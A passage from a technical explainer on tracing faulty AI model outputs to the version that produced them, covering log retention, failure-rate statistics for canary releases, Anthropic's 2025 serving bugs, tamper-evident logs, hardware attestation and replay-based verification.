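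OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted logs lasted about four and a half months. On October 9, the two sides agreed to end it as of September 26, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had named, wherever the requests came from.

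In a separate dispute, OpenAI was appealing in November 2025 against a ruling that it hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, sampled at random from December 2022 to November 2024. It agreed to comply in the meantime but denied that the data were relevant, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample excluded business and API customers.

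The judge's concern about deleted chats also applies to incident records. People may be quicker to delete a conversation about an illness than one about a recipe, so the surviving text can make a medical fault look rarer than it was. Her order covers output logs and doesn't mention model versions. Without a version field, the saved logs would show what ChatGPT wrote but not which version wrote it. An operator that can already separate some records from the rest can also more easily offer a court only some of them.

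### Keeping records longer or deleting them sooner

Supporters of long retention can point out that lost evidence is seldom recovered. Without the record, a person whose injury appears late has little chance of tracing it to a model version, and the operator can't show that its system never gave the advice blamed for it. Old records also help investigators work out how many people a fault affected when it is discovered a year after it began.

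Deleting data early limits how much a thief could steal. At 400 million responses a day, a store of 30 days' content would hold 12 billion responses, and a store of two years' content would hold 292 billion. A court can also order the operator to hand over whatever it still has. The EDPB notes that re-identification tends to get easier with time, because techniques improve and more outside information becomes available. People may also avoid asking about their health if they expect a permanent record.

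Most of these objections concern the content, while much of the case for long retention concerns the version data. This favours a tiered schedule. For the example above it might look like this:

| Records | Kept for | Storage in use |
|---|---|---:|
| Content | 30 days | 120 TB |
| Full version rows | Six months | 15 TB |
| Reduced rows | From six months to two years | 18 TB |
| Register entries, without weights | As long as any row refers to them | Under 1 TB |

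A reduced row takes 84 bytes and holds only the response ID, the date, the configuration identifier and the keyed output hash. The schedule needs about 5% of the storage that keeping everything for two years would take. Of the 200 incidents, 120 would have both content and a full row, 50 would have only a full row, 24 would have only a reduced row, and 6 would have no record.

In the 74 cases with a row but no content, the operator depends on what the user saved. If the woman with the medicines question kept an exact copy of the answer, the operator can check it against the output hash and find the configuration. If she also kept her question, the operator can run it again on the archived version. A screenshot is much more useful if the app prints a short form of the response ID beneath each answer. The ID would also let the operator find her row after deleting the link to her account. PPC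 Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025* notes that people keep their right of access to pseudonymised data unless the operator can show that it cannot identify them. If she supplied the ID, the operator would be able to identify her again.

The schedule works less well for chat apps that show users their past conversations. These apps keep the text until the user deletes it, and any response IDs stored with it link the rows to the user's account, so the rows remain personal data for as long as the chat exists.

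Before deleting rows, the operator can count how many responses each configuration served each day. These exposure counts take up almost no space and rarely reveal anything about one person, although the count for a canary release with three users might.

An incident hold suspends deletion for selected records. When a complaint arrives, the system should immediately copy the session, its rows, the retrieved passages and the checkpoint to a separate store, before anyone reads the complaint. That copy alone can't show how common the fault was, so the operator could add a random sample of other responses from the same configuration. A sample of 500 would have a 99.3% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of responses (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). But the people in that sample did not complain, so keeping their conversations needs a stronger justification and an earlier deletion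 date than keeping the complainant's. A hold also can't recover content that was deleted before the complaint arrived.

Operators can instead ask users for permission to keep their conversations. A report button could attach the response ID automatically and offer to keep the conversation until an investigation ends. In 2024, Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data?* gave a period of ten years for data submitted with feedback or bug reports, far longer than for ordinary prompts. But such reports come only from people who noticed a problem, and someone who believed the advice about the two medicines would have had no reason to press the button. Conversations can also contain details about people who haven't given permission, such as a parent whose prescriptions the user mentions.

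Strictly limiting who can read the content makes it less risky to keep. Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers read the conversations it retains from Mythos-class models, and only by a controlled route, for example after its safety systems flag one. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Such limits can slow an investigation, as Anthropic's privacy rules did in August 2025. Automated checks could partly make up for the limits. If a classifier attached a category to each response without storing the text, engineers could compare the rate of flagged answers between configurations without reading any. But a classifier trained to spot misuse would probably miss a wrong dose written in a calm, helpful tone.

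A judge can order the operator to produce conversations even if its access rules bar its own engineers from reading them. If the customer holds the only encryption keys, the operator can't comply on its own, and the judge may order the customer to produce the conversations instead.

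## Finding the responsible version when several are running

Suppose the version record shows that the answer about the two medicines came from version B, a canary release meant to replace version A. Version A may give the same advice just as often, so the record alone doesn't show that B is worse. To find out, the operator defines the failure, counts failures and responses for each configuration, and compares the failure rates. The operator then checks whether the two versions received different kinds of requests, and rolls B back or re-runs requests to confirm the result.

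### Defining and counting failures

The definition should be narrow enough for two reviewers to agree on most cases, and the operator should settle on it before looking at the counts for each version. "Bad medical advice" is too vague, and "calls a combination of medicines safe when the interaction database lists it as dangerous" is much easier to apply. The reviewers should not know which version wrote an answer, because someone who already suspects version B may judge its answers more harshly.

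Complaints are the easiest sign of failure to count, but their number depends on how readily people complain. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated reports that its programming agent, Codex, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) recounts that the company improved its feedback command and encouraged people to use it, and that engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. Weekly complaints could therefore have risen even if Codex had stayed the same. Comparing versions within the same week largely avoids this problem, as long as users of both are equally likely to complain.

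The operator also needs to know how many responses each version produced, ideally counting only those that could have failed in the way defined. For the medicines assistant, these are answers about combinations of medicines. If questions about combinations made up a larger share of B's questions than of A's, B would have a higher failure rate across all responses even if it answered those questions equally well.

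A new version can also look better than it is because its users have had less time to complain. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026), a study of what to do when a model's performance declines, deals with the same delay by calculating accuracy only up to the latest point for which the correct answers have arrived. An operator who can't wait that long could compare both versions using only complaints that arrive within two days of the response.

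### A worked example

Suppose past records show that one response in 10,000 fails. Over the next million responses, the operator counts these failures:

| Version | Responses | Failures | Failures per 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 950,000 | 95 | 1.0 |
| B | 50,000 | 20 | 4.0 |
| **Both** | **1,000,000** | **115** | **1.15** |

The operator would have expected 100 failures in total. If failures are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected number, here 10. The total of 115 is only 1.5 standard deviations above the expected number. Chance alone would produce a total at least that high about 8% of the time, so an alarm based only on the total would probably not go off.

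The separate counts are far more revealing. At the old rate, B should have had 5 failures, and the chance of 20 or more is

P(X ≥ 20) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀¹⁹ e⁻⁵ 5ᵏ / k! ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷,

or about 3 in 10 million. An operator without a reliable past rate can use the fact that B served 5% of the responses. If both versions were equally good, each failure would have a 5% chance of coming from B, and at least 20 of the 115 would do so about once in a million times.

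These probabilities measure how unlikely the result would be by chance, not how much worse B is. The best estimate is that B fails four times as often as A, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.5 to 6.5 times.

Even so, only 20 of the 115 failures, or 17%, came from B. If a user sends in one of these failed answers and the operator has no version record for it, A is still the likelier source, because it served 19 times as many responses. If s is B's share of responses and r the failure rate of each version, the chance that an unlabelled failure came from B is

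P(B | failure) = s·r_B / (s·r_B + (1 − s)·r_A).

If version B handles 5% of the traffic and version A handles the rest, B's failure rate would have to be more than 19 times A's for B to be the more likely source of a given failure. Comparing failure rates can therefore give engineers good reason to withdraw B without showing which version produced a particular unlabelled answer.

A reliable label identifies the version that produced a failure, but it doesn't show whether the failure would have happened anyway. At A's rate, B would have had about 5 failures instead of 20, so about 15 are extra. The counts don't show whether the woman's answer was one of those 15.

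### How wrong labels hide a difference

Suppose version A produced 950,000 responses and version B produced 50,000, and the records attribute 5% of each version's responses to the other. B's count then loses 2,500 of its own responses and gains 47,500 of A's, so half of the responses labelled B come from A. If the true failure rates are 1 per 10,000 for A and 4 per 10,000 for B, B's apparent rate falls to 2.5 per 10,000.

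| Labels that are wrong | Responses labelled B | Share really from B | Apparent ratio of B's rate to A's |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 50,000 | 100% | 4.0 |
| 1% | 59,000 | 84% | 3.5 |
| 5% | 95,000 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 140,000 | 32% | 1.9 |

Small canaries suffer most, because even a low error rate in the main version's labels adds many responses to the canary's count.

Wrong labels shrink the difference in this way if the labeling errors are unrelated to the failures. If they are related, they can create a difference that doesn't exist. For example, if a log overwrites A's stalled answer with B's retry, investigators would blame B for what A wrote.

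A router fault can also mislabel responses. In August 2026, a ChatGPT subscriber wrote on OpenAI's forum that the company had acknowledged and fixed a fault that sent about 3% of "Pro" and "Thinking" turns to GPT-5.5-mini (*Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*). Only a log of the model that served each turn would have distinguished the misrouted turns from the rest.

### When the versions serve different users

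B can also have a higher failure rate because it received harder requests. Statisticians call this confounding: something other than the version differs between the two groups and affects the failure rate. Suppose the operator released B to clinics first, and clinics ask about unusual combinations of medicines. The totals from the worked example could then break down like this:

| Customers | A: responses | A: failures | B: responses | B: failures |
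|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clinics | 40,000 | 19 | 40,000 | 19 |
| Everyone else | 910,000 | 76 | 10,000 | 1 |
| **Total** | **950,000** | **95** | **50,000** | **20** |

Version B's overall failure rate is four times version A's only because 80% of B's responses went to clinics, compared with 4% of A's. For clinics, both versions fail 4.75 times per 10,000 responses, so rolling B back would not reduce their failures. For everyone else, A fails 0.8 times per 10,000 responses and B fails 1.0 times, though B's figure is based on a single failure.

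Most staged releases carry this risk, because operators choose the order for practical reasons. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, sends a software update through test environments, then to a lightly used region, and later to busier ones. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that Azure uses to decide which update caused a fault. Azure made more than 300 updates a day, and about 45% of its server clusters received several in one day. Faults also varied by day of the week, because customers created more virtual machines on weekdays. An update released on a Monday could therefore appear to cause a rise in errors that happened every Monday.

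Gandalf compares what happened before and after each update on the same machines. A fault that follows an update counts as a vote against it, and a fault that comes before the update counts as a veto. If P is the number of votes within some period and B here stands for the number of vetoes, the score for that period is

log((P − B + 1) / (B + 1)).

An update with 30 faults after it and 2 before scores about 2.3. With 28 before, it would score about −2.3, and Gandalf would rule it out because the faults were already there. This rule helps in cases like one where containers kept failing before and after an operating system update on more than 200 clusters, and the cause was defective firmware. Gandalf gives more weight to faults soon after an update and checks what share of the machines with the fault had received the update.

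Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software that runs beneath customers' virtual machines, and 92.4% of its alarms there were correct. One of its errors resembles the clinic's lost scans. An update deleted an important folder without causing an immediate fault. A later update to another component failed because the folder was missing, and Gandalf identified the later update as the cause.

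An AI operator can make similar checks with version records, comparing A and B within each region, customer type and day, and looking at the clinics' failure rate from before they received B. Comparing within groups can also uncover a fault that affects only one group. But these checks cover only recorded differences. If the clinics that agreed to try B early also had the most complicated patients, the records may not show it.

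### Why random assignment helps

Random assignment also accounts for unrecorded differences. If a random 5% of users receive B, both versions get roughly the same proportions of clinics, difficult questions and Monday traffic. Any remaining imbalance is due to chance, which the significance test already allows for. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, use this to explain why Netflix's randomised canaries can show that new software caused a change in performance.

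Operators usually randomise by hashing the user's ID together with the experiment's name and assigning B to users whose hash falls in the lowest 5% of possible values. The same user always gets the same version, and including the experiment's name keeps the assignments of different experiments independent. *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026) describes an advertising test that assigned people this way if they had a persistent identifier. For people who had opted out of tracking, it randomised each request separately.

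Randomly assigning each request to a model version is less suitable for conversations, because each answer builds on earlier ones and an error made by version B could later look like a failure of version A. Assigning each user or session to a single version avoids this.

A bug can still break randomisation, so the operator should check that the groups were alike before the test. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) reports no material differences between randomised groups of customers in their earlier traffic and rates of escalation to human staff, among other measures. The operator should also compare everyone assigned to B with everyone assigned to A, because if people who dislike B can switch back, those who stay may have the easiest questions.

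All this requires the operator to randomise before the incident. When a complaint arrives after an ordinary staged release, the operator has to work with whatever order the release followed.

### Counting users as well as responses

The probability of 3 in 10 million is correct only if the 20 failures were independent. But a user who gets a bad answer may ask the same question again, and sticky routing may return her to the same faulty server. If B's failures came in groups of five, there were four independent events where the operator would have expected one. Four or more would occur by chance about 2% of the time, which is much weaker evidence against B.

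Operators can count the users who had at least one failure as well as the failures themselves. The two groups of users need to be similarly active, because people who send more requests have more chances to see a failure. Operators can also estimate the noise by drawing many random samples of users, keeping all of each user's requests together, and recalculating the ratio of B's failure rate to A's for each sample. If the ratio changes greatly depending on whether three particular people are in the sample, the evidence against B depends on those three people.

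The number of affected users also matters to a regulator, because a fault in under 1% of responses can reach a large share of users if each makes many requests.

### Several changes at once

Randomly assigning users to version B measures the combined effect of everything new in B. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports an A/B test of an update that combined a new model with changes to the client program. Users with the update dismissed 10.06% fewer code suggestions, but the test can't show how much of that difference came from the model. In a separate comparison with the model unchanged, stopping the client from showing ignored suggestions again cut dismissals by 22.40%, so a change to the client alone can have a large effect.

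Some companies accept this limit. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes a search platform whose A/B tests bundle many changes. The platform's engineers estimated each change's effect offline and made no claim about how any single change affected live users.

If the weights and the prompt have both changed, the operator can separate their effects by testing all four combinations. Suppose that on a test set the old weights fail 10 times with the old prompt and 25 times with the new one, and the new weights fail 11 times with the old prompt and 27 times with the new one. The new prompt is then the likely cause. If instead the new weights with the new prompt failed 27 times and the other three combinations about 10 times each, the fault would come from the two changes acting together, and undoing either would fix it.

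The effects of changes released to different users on different dates are harder to separate afterward. This was the difficulty with the three Claude Code changes of spring 2026. Anthropic said their combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

In the Codex investigation, OpenAI first reduced the number of things that could vary. According to Tibo, its engineers removed over 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of a product on or off, and moved all employees to the setup that customers used. The new feedback command let them trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that ran it. They also trained models to predict whether users kept coming back from hour to hour. The inputs were the AI model, client version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription plan.

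That analysis gave only weak support to a suspicion about older hardware, because users on older machines might have differed in other ways. But OpenAI also ran the same evaluations on each type of hardware, found slightly worse results on some of the older machines, and removed those machines.

The team found no single large cause. Codex performed worse in sessions that compacted context more often, and more sessions were using compaction over time. People were also connecting more tools, so Codex's work had changed along with its software. A bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose sometimes made Codex switch language mid-answer. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, too few to explain a general decline.

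### Many comparisons and repeated checks

An operator with 40 configurations and 25 kinds of failure can make 1,000 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of them would look significant even if every configuration were equally good. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here lowers it to 0.005%. In the worked example, the evidence against B passes this test easily if the failures were independent, but fails it if they came in groups of five.

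The fall in dismissed Copilot suggestions also stopped being significant after a Bonferroni correction, but it may still have been real. The correction is strict and can miss real faults when an operator compares many versions, so a suspicious result that fails it is a reason to collect more data.

Checking one comparison repeatedly has a similar effect. If an operator tests a canary at the 5% threshold after each of ten equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Lindon and colleagues found that Netflix's developers checked repeatedly to catch faults early, using tests that were valid for only one check. They replaced those tests with sequential tests, which keep the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often anyone looks. The new tests also compare whole distributions, because two versions can take the same average time to start a film while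 one makes a few viewers wait far longer.

If a complaint leads the operator to suspect B, the operator should not also count it as evidence against B. Leaving out the woman's answer reduces B's failures from 20 to 19, which makes little difference here, but leaving out one failure would matter a great deal if B had only two.

### Rolling back and re-running to confirm

If B caused the extra failures, its users should have fewer failures after a rollback. Over their next 50,000 responses, the operator would expect about 5 failures if B was the cause and about 20 if it was not. If B was not the cause, the chance of seeing nine or fewer would be about 1 in 200.

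Failures can fall after a rollback even if version B didn't cause them, because operators tend to roll back when failures are unusually frequent, and such peaks often pass by themselves. Returning a random half of B's users to A first would allow a fair comparison over the same days, but it would leave the other half exposed to B. If the failures involve dangerous medical advice, the operator should roll everyone back and accept the weaker evidence.

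The rollback will also fail if the fault lies in something that both versions use, such as the interaction database. Sadeghian and colleagues' method handles the two kinds of fault differently. After a rollback caused by corrupted input data, it stops retraining until the data recover or a time limit expires. After a rollback caused by a poor new model, it allows retraining sooner in an emergency. However, in their simulations, which used conventional prediction models, removing the canary stage, and with it the ability to roll back, improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams when retraining was counted as no worse than one wrong prediction.

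Engineers can also re-run recorded requests on both versions, starting with requests that failed before, because failures are so rare that 1,000 ordinary requests would probably produce none. If one of these requests fails 10% of the time on B and 2% on A, 200 runs on each would give about 20 failures on B and 4 on A. Re-running only B's failed requests would bias the comparison against B, because the engineers chose them for having failed there, so they should include A's failed requests too.

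### Anthropic's three faults of August 2025

Anthropic faced most of these problems together in August and September 2025, when three faults in its serving systems overlapped. The first misrouted 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in early August, rising to 16% in the worst hour. Deployments on August 25 and 26 introduced the other two.

One of the August deployments misconfigured the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. This output corruption affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

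The other fault was in the compiler that prepares the model's code for TPUs. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and its engineers added a workaround. They later traced the problem to numerical precision. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable. In late August 2025, the engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix this and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. It had also been hiding a separate fault in the shortcut for finding the most probable tokens.

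The rewrite of the sampling code triggered a fault in the compiler. Comparing the builds before and after the rewrite would have led an investigator to the sampling code, but not straight to the compiler.

Anthropic's understanding of the faults changed several times. In a notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, it attributed 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1 to a rollout of the serving software. It had rolled that model back and was doing the same for Opus 4. The dates suggest this was the output corruption, which continued on Sonnet 4 for several more days. On September 9, Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two faults: the misrouting and one that affected Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second fault. The postmortem of September 17 described three faults.

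The faults were hard to separate, partly because users' early reports looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic's head of reliability, Todd Underwood, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), said the company had also had capacity and reliability problems for much of July and August, so some complaints may have been about those. Each fault also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. The misrouting slightly affected Amazon's and Google's cloud services, but the output corruption and the compiler fault affected neither.

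Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also kept engineers from seeing many of the examples they needed, especially conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

The misrouting also shows how much counts of affected users and affected responses can differ. It affected about 30% of Claude Code users. If each request had carried an independent 0.8% risk, a user would have reached a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message after only about 45 requests. However, the risks were not independent because routing was sticky.

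Anthropic did not publish its request logs, so the table below is an inference from the way each fault behaved.

| Fault | Fields that would probably have separated it | Fields that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Server pool and input length | Model name, weights digest |
| Output corruption | Hardware type and serving configuration | Weights digest |
| Compiler fault | Serving build and hardware type, but only as a difference in average rates | Weights digest, batching settings |

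In the misrouting case, suppose 1% of answers normally draw a complaint, but 5% do when they come from the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall complaint rate rises only to 1.03%, which is easy to miss. Calculating the rate separately for each server pool would show 1% and 5% from the first day. The pool for long inputs might also receive harder requests, so a fair comparison would include only requests with short inputs.

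Recording the pool would also have shown when the misrouting ended. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, but did not finish rolling it out until September 16 on its own platform and Google's, and September 18 on Amazon's. An investigator who relied on the September 4 date could have wrongly ruled out misrouting for some later answers.

For the output corruption, a program could have counted answers containing characters from unexpected scripts and compared the rates by hardware type and configuration, without anyone reading a conversation. Anthropic has since added tests for such characters to its deployment process. The version fields would still have been necessary because the same symptom can have different causes. For example, Codex's language switches came from a bug in another company's sampling code.

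The compiler fault would have been the hardest to trace. A comparison of TPU builds might have shown that answers got worse on average after the rewrite. But the fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, so good and bad answers could share the same configuration identifier. Adding the batch size to each row would have helped somewhat, although on many servers it changes during a response as other requests start and finish. The fault also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

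## Checking a record that is missing, wrong or disputed

Comparing failure rates only works if the version records are right. Suppose the operator tells the woman who asked about the two medicines that version A produced her answer, and she doubts it. Someone may have changed the record after she complained, or the gateway may have stored the wrong version. She may also have seen many answers from version A and think this one sounds different. A tamper-evident log can reveal later changes, hardware attestation can confirm which weights a server had loaded, and re-running the request can show whether the answer fits the version.

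### Showing that nobody changed the log

In a hash chain, each record's hash depends on the record before it. The logging program that Ojewale and colleagues wrote computes a SHA-256 hash, H, of each record's contents together with the previous record's hash. The first record uses the word GENESIS instead. A log of four responses would look like this:

| Record | Version | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
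| 1 | A | h₁ = H(GENESIS, record 1) |
| 2 | B | h₂ = H(h₁, record 2) |
| 3 | A | h₃ = H(h₂, record 3) |
| 4 | A | h₄ = H(h₃, record 4) |

Suppose an employee changes record 2 from version B to version A. A checking program recomputes the hashes from the start, gets a different value for h₂ and reports a mismatch at record 2. If the employee replaces h₂ too, the mismatch moves to record 3, because h₃ was computed from the old h₂. But if the employee can rewrite the whole log, they can recompute h₂, h₃ and h₄ in a fraction of a second, and the log will then pass the check.

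The solution is to give someone outside the company a copy of h₄, which won't match the recomputed value. The copy also lets a checker detect records missing from the end of the log. A chain that has lost record 4 still replays without a mismatch, so the checker has to know what the last hash should be. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated it, but this works only if the checker has that hash.

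To check record 2 against h₄, the woman would also need records 3 and 4, which belong to other users. On a service with 400 million responses a day, she might need hundreds of millions of records. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs:

L₁ = H(record 1), L₂ = H(record 2), L₃ = H(record 3), L₄ = H(record 4)

N₁₂ = H(L₁, L₂), N₃₄ = H(L₃, L₄)

R = H(N₁₂, N₃₄)

The operator publishes the root, R. To prove that record 2 is in the log, it gives the woman her record, L₁ and N₃₄. She computes L₂ from the record, N₁₂ from L₁ and L₂, and R from N₁₂ and N₃₄. She then compares her result with the published root. The proof consists of two hashes, or 64 bytes. For 400 million records it takes 29 hashes, or 928 bytes, because each extra hash doubles the number of records the tree can hold. The operator can also use the tree to prove that records have only been added to the log. If it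 published N₁₂ when the log had two records, it can later supply N₃₄ to prove that R still contains them unchanged.

The operator digitally signs the root, R, with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, so the operator can't later deny having issued that root. It could still sign two different roots and show one to the woman and the other to a regulator, and they would find out only by comparing the roots. Where several companies or teams write to one log, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each sign its own entries. They also suggest that companies exchange signed references containing only hashes and a few harmless fields, such as version identifiers. A customer could then check a link to its provider's log without reading the log.

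The operator sends the root R to an outside timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. The signature shows that the records under R existed by that time. If the operator sends a root every hour, an employee has at most an hour to change a record unnoticed.

Deleting data can break these proofs. If an operator trims its rows after six months, their bytes change and the old hashes no longer match. The operator can avoid this by making one hash of the fields it will keep and another of the fields it will delete, and using both in the tree. Each hash must include its own random value. The operator deletes the second hash's random value along with the fields, so that nobody can recover the deleted data by guessing.

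None of this shows that a record was true when the operator wrote it, or that a missing record ever existed. If the gateway copied the wrong version from the deployment plan, the log will preserve the mistake. The app could help with missing records by giving the user a receipt with each answer, in the form of a signed hash of the record. She could then show that the operator had created a record even if the operator later failed to produce one.

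### Confirming which weights a server loaded

Hardware attestation provides evidence about the server that doesn't rest only on the operator's word. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine can't read or change. The process has four steps:

1. The processor hashes the serving software as it loads it into the protected area.
2. That software reads the weight files into protected memory and computes their digest.
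3. A verifier sends a random number, and the processor signs a report containing the number, the software's hash and the weights digest. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the chip maker's certificate and compares both hashes with the expected values.

A report like this describes a server at one moment. To link the report to a particular answer, the protected software can create a signing key, include the public half in the report and sign each response together with the weights digest. If the operator stores that signature in the version record, someone can check it months later.

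The slowdown from the protection seems manageable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 with and without it. With 64 requests at a time, total output fell by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, output fell by 15%.

Attestation requires the verifier to trust the chip maker instead of the operator. The operator still has physical access to the machine, so the evidence is only as strong as the chip's resistance to tampering. The verifier also has to know which hashes to expect. Cai and colleagues conclude that attestation needs open-source serving software and some way to distribute or verify model hashes. If the model is closed, an outsider can see a hash but not know which weights it identifies. Two matching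 hashes would still show that two answers came from the same weights, and a regulator with the company's release register could look up the hash.

Attestation also doesn't show whether the software works properly. In August 2025, it would have confirmed which build Anthropic's servers were running, but it would not have revealed the compiler fault in that build. It doesn't cover the harness either, unless the harness also runs in a protected area.

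Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need to trust the chip, but they were far too slow for this in 2025. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove each pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At one pass per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

### Why the same request can give a different answer

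In a replay, the operator loads the recorded configuration, enters the recorded input and seed, and generates the answer again. Getting the same long answer is strong evidence that the record is right, though the record may still be right if the answer differs.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, found that answers vary mainly because the number of requests a server processes together, the batch size, keeps changing. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. If a server receives exactly the same batch of requests twice, it computes exactly the same results. This finding differs from a common explanation, which is that the many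 parts of a GPU finish their work in an unpredictable order.

The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Once two answers differ by a word, the model is continuing different texts, so the answers can differ more as they go on.

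The lab then rewrote the three operations responsible so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In attention, for instance, the old software divided a long text into as many pieces as would keep the GPU busy. The new version uses pieces of a fixed size, so it splits 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. A test with 1,000 short answers from a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, although the lab had done little to optimise the code.

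An operator has to be using such software when the model generates the original answer, because switching it on only for the replay can't recreate the batch that the original answer shared. The results may also differ on another type of GPU or another version of the software. For a medical product, being able to replay answers reliably might be worth a slower service.

### Checking a recorded answer against a model

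An operator that didn't serve its answers this way can still check them without generating anything new. It feeds the recorded answer back into the model, which computes at each position how likely the next recorded token was. Because each calculation starts from the recorded text, a small difference early on doesn't change everything after it. The check is also fast, because the model can process all the tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput at three to five times that of ordinary generation.

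This can help even when the version record is missing. Suppose version B served 5% of responses and version A served the rest, and the operator has the woman's exact question and answer but no record of the version. It can compare the probability that each version gives to the answer:

P(answer | B) / P(answer | A) = ∏ₜ p_B(yₜ) / p_A(yₜ),

where yₜ is the token at position t. If B gives each of 500 tokens a probability 1% higher than A does, the ratio is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. Before looking at the text, the odds were 19 to 1 in favour of A. Afterwards they are 145 to 19 in favour of B, which is a probability of about 88%. The calculation assumes that one of these two versions wrote the answer and that the operator has reconstructed the whole input correctly. A wrong system prompt could shift the probabilities by more than the difference between the versions.

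A recorded seed makes the check much stricter. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. A verifier who has the seed can reproduce those numbers and calculate which token should have won. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, measures how far the recorded token t* fell short of the winner:

δ = maxᵢ(ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓ_t* + T·g_t*),

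where ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, gᵢ the random number and T the temperature. If the recorded token is the winner, δ is zero. Honest servers differ slightly because of rounding, but more than 98% of their tokens matched the verifier's. The method averages δ over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than rounding would explain.

The team tested three open models with up to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each setup. They measured detection by AUC at false-alarm rates of up to 1%. An AUC of 1 means a test separates faulty setups from honest ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. Token-DiFR detected weights rounded to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens, so one ordinary answer could be enough. Detecting a KV cache stored in 8 bits was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The standard score couldn't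 reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on the largest model when honest servers used different kinds of GPU.

Token-DiFR suits an operator's own archive, since the basic version row already includes the seed. The verifier also needs the weights, the full text and the exact sampling code. For a closed model, only the operator or an auditor it admits can have all of these. For an open model, customers can send requests at temperature zero, where the seed doesn't matter, and check the answers against their own copy of the model. But a dishonest provider could pass this check by running the proper model only for requests at temperature zero.

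Another approach is to save some of the model's internal values while it writes. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) record the 128 largest values from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding disturbs large values least. They compress each set to 258 bytes. A verifier runs the same text through the claimed model and compares the values, allowing for small differences. In tests on three open models, they report no false alarms and no missed changes to the model, prompt or precision. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's fixed threshold missed smaller changes such as quantisation, but that a separate classifier could detect 4-bit weights from the saved values. Their own version, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit weights with only two tokens and needed 25–75% less data.

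A 1,500-token answer would need about 12 KB of TOPLOC data, over 70 times the size of the basic version row. The data also show only that the claimed model processed the text, not that it generated it. An operator could write any answer, run it through that model and save values that match perfectly.

### Testing an API from the outside

Customers usually have neither the weights nor the operator's logs, but they can send test requests and compare the answers with a reference. The results describe the API only on the day of the test, so they can't show what produced an earlier answer unless the customer was already testing at that time.

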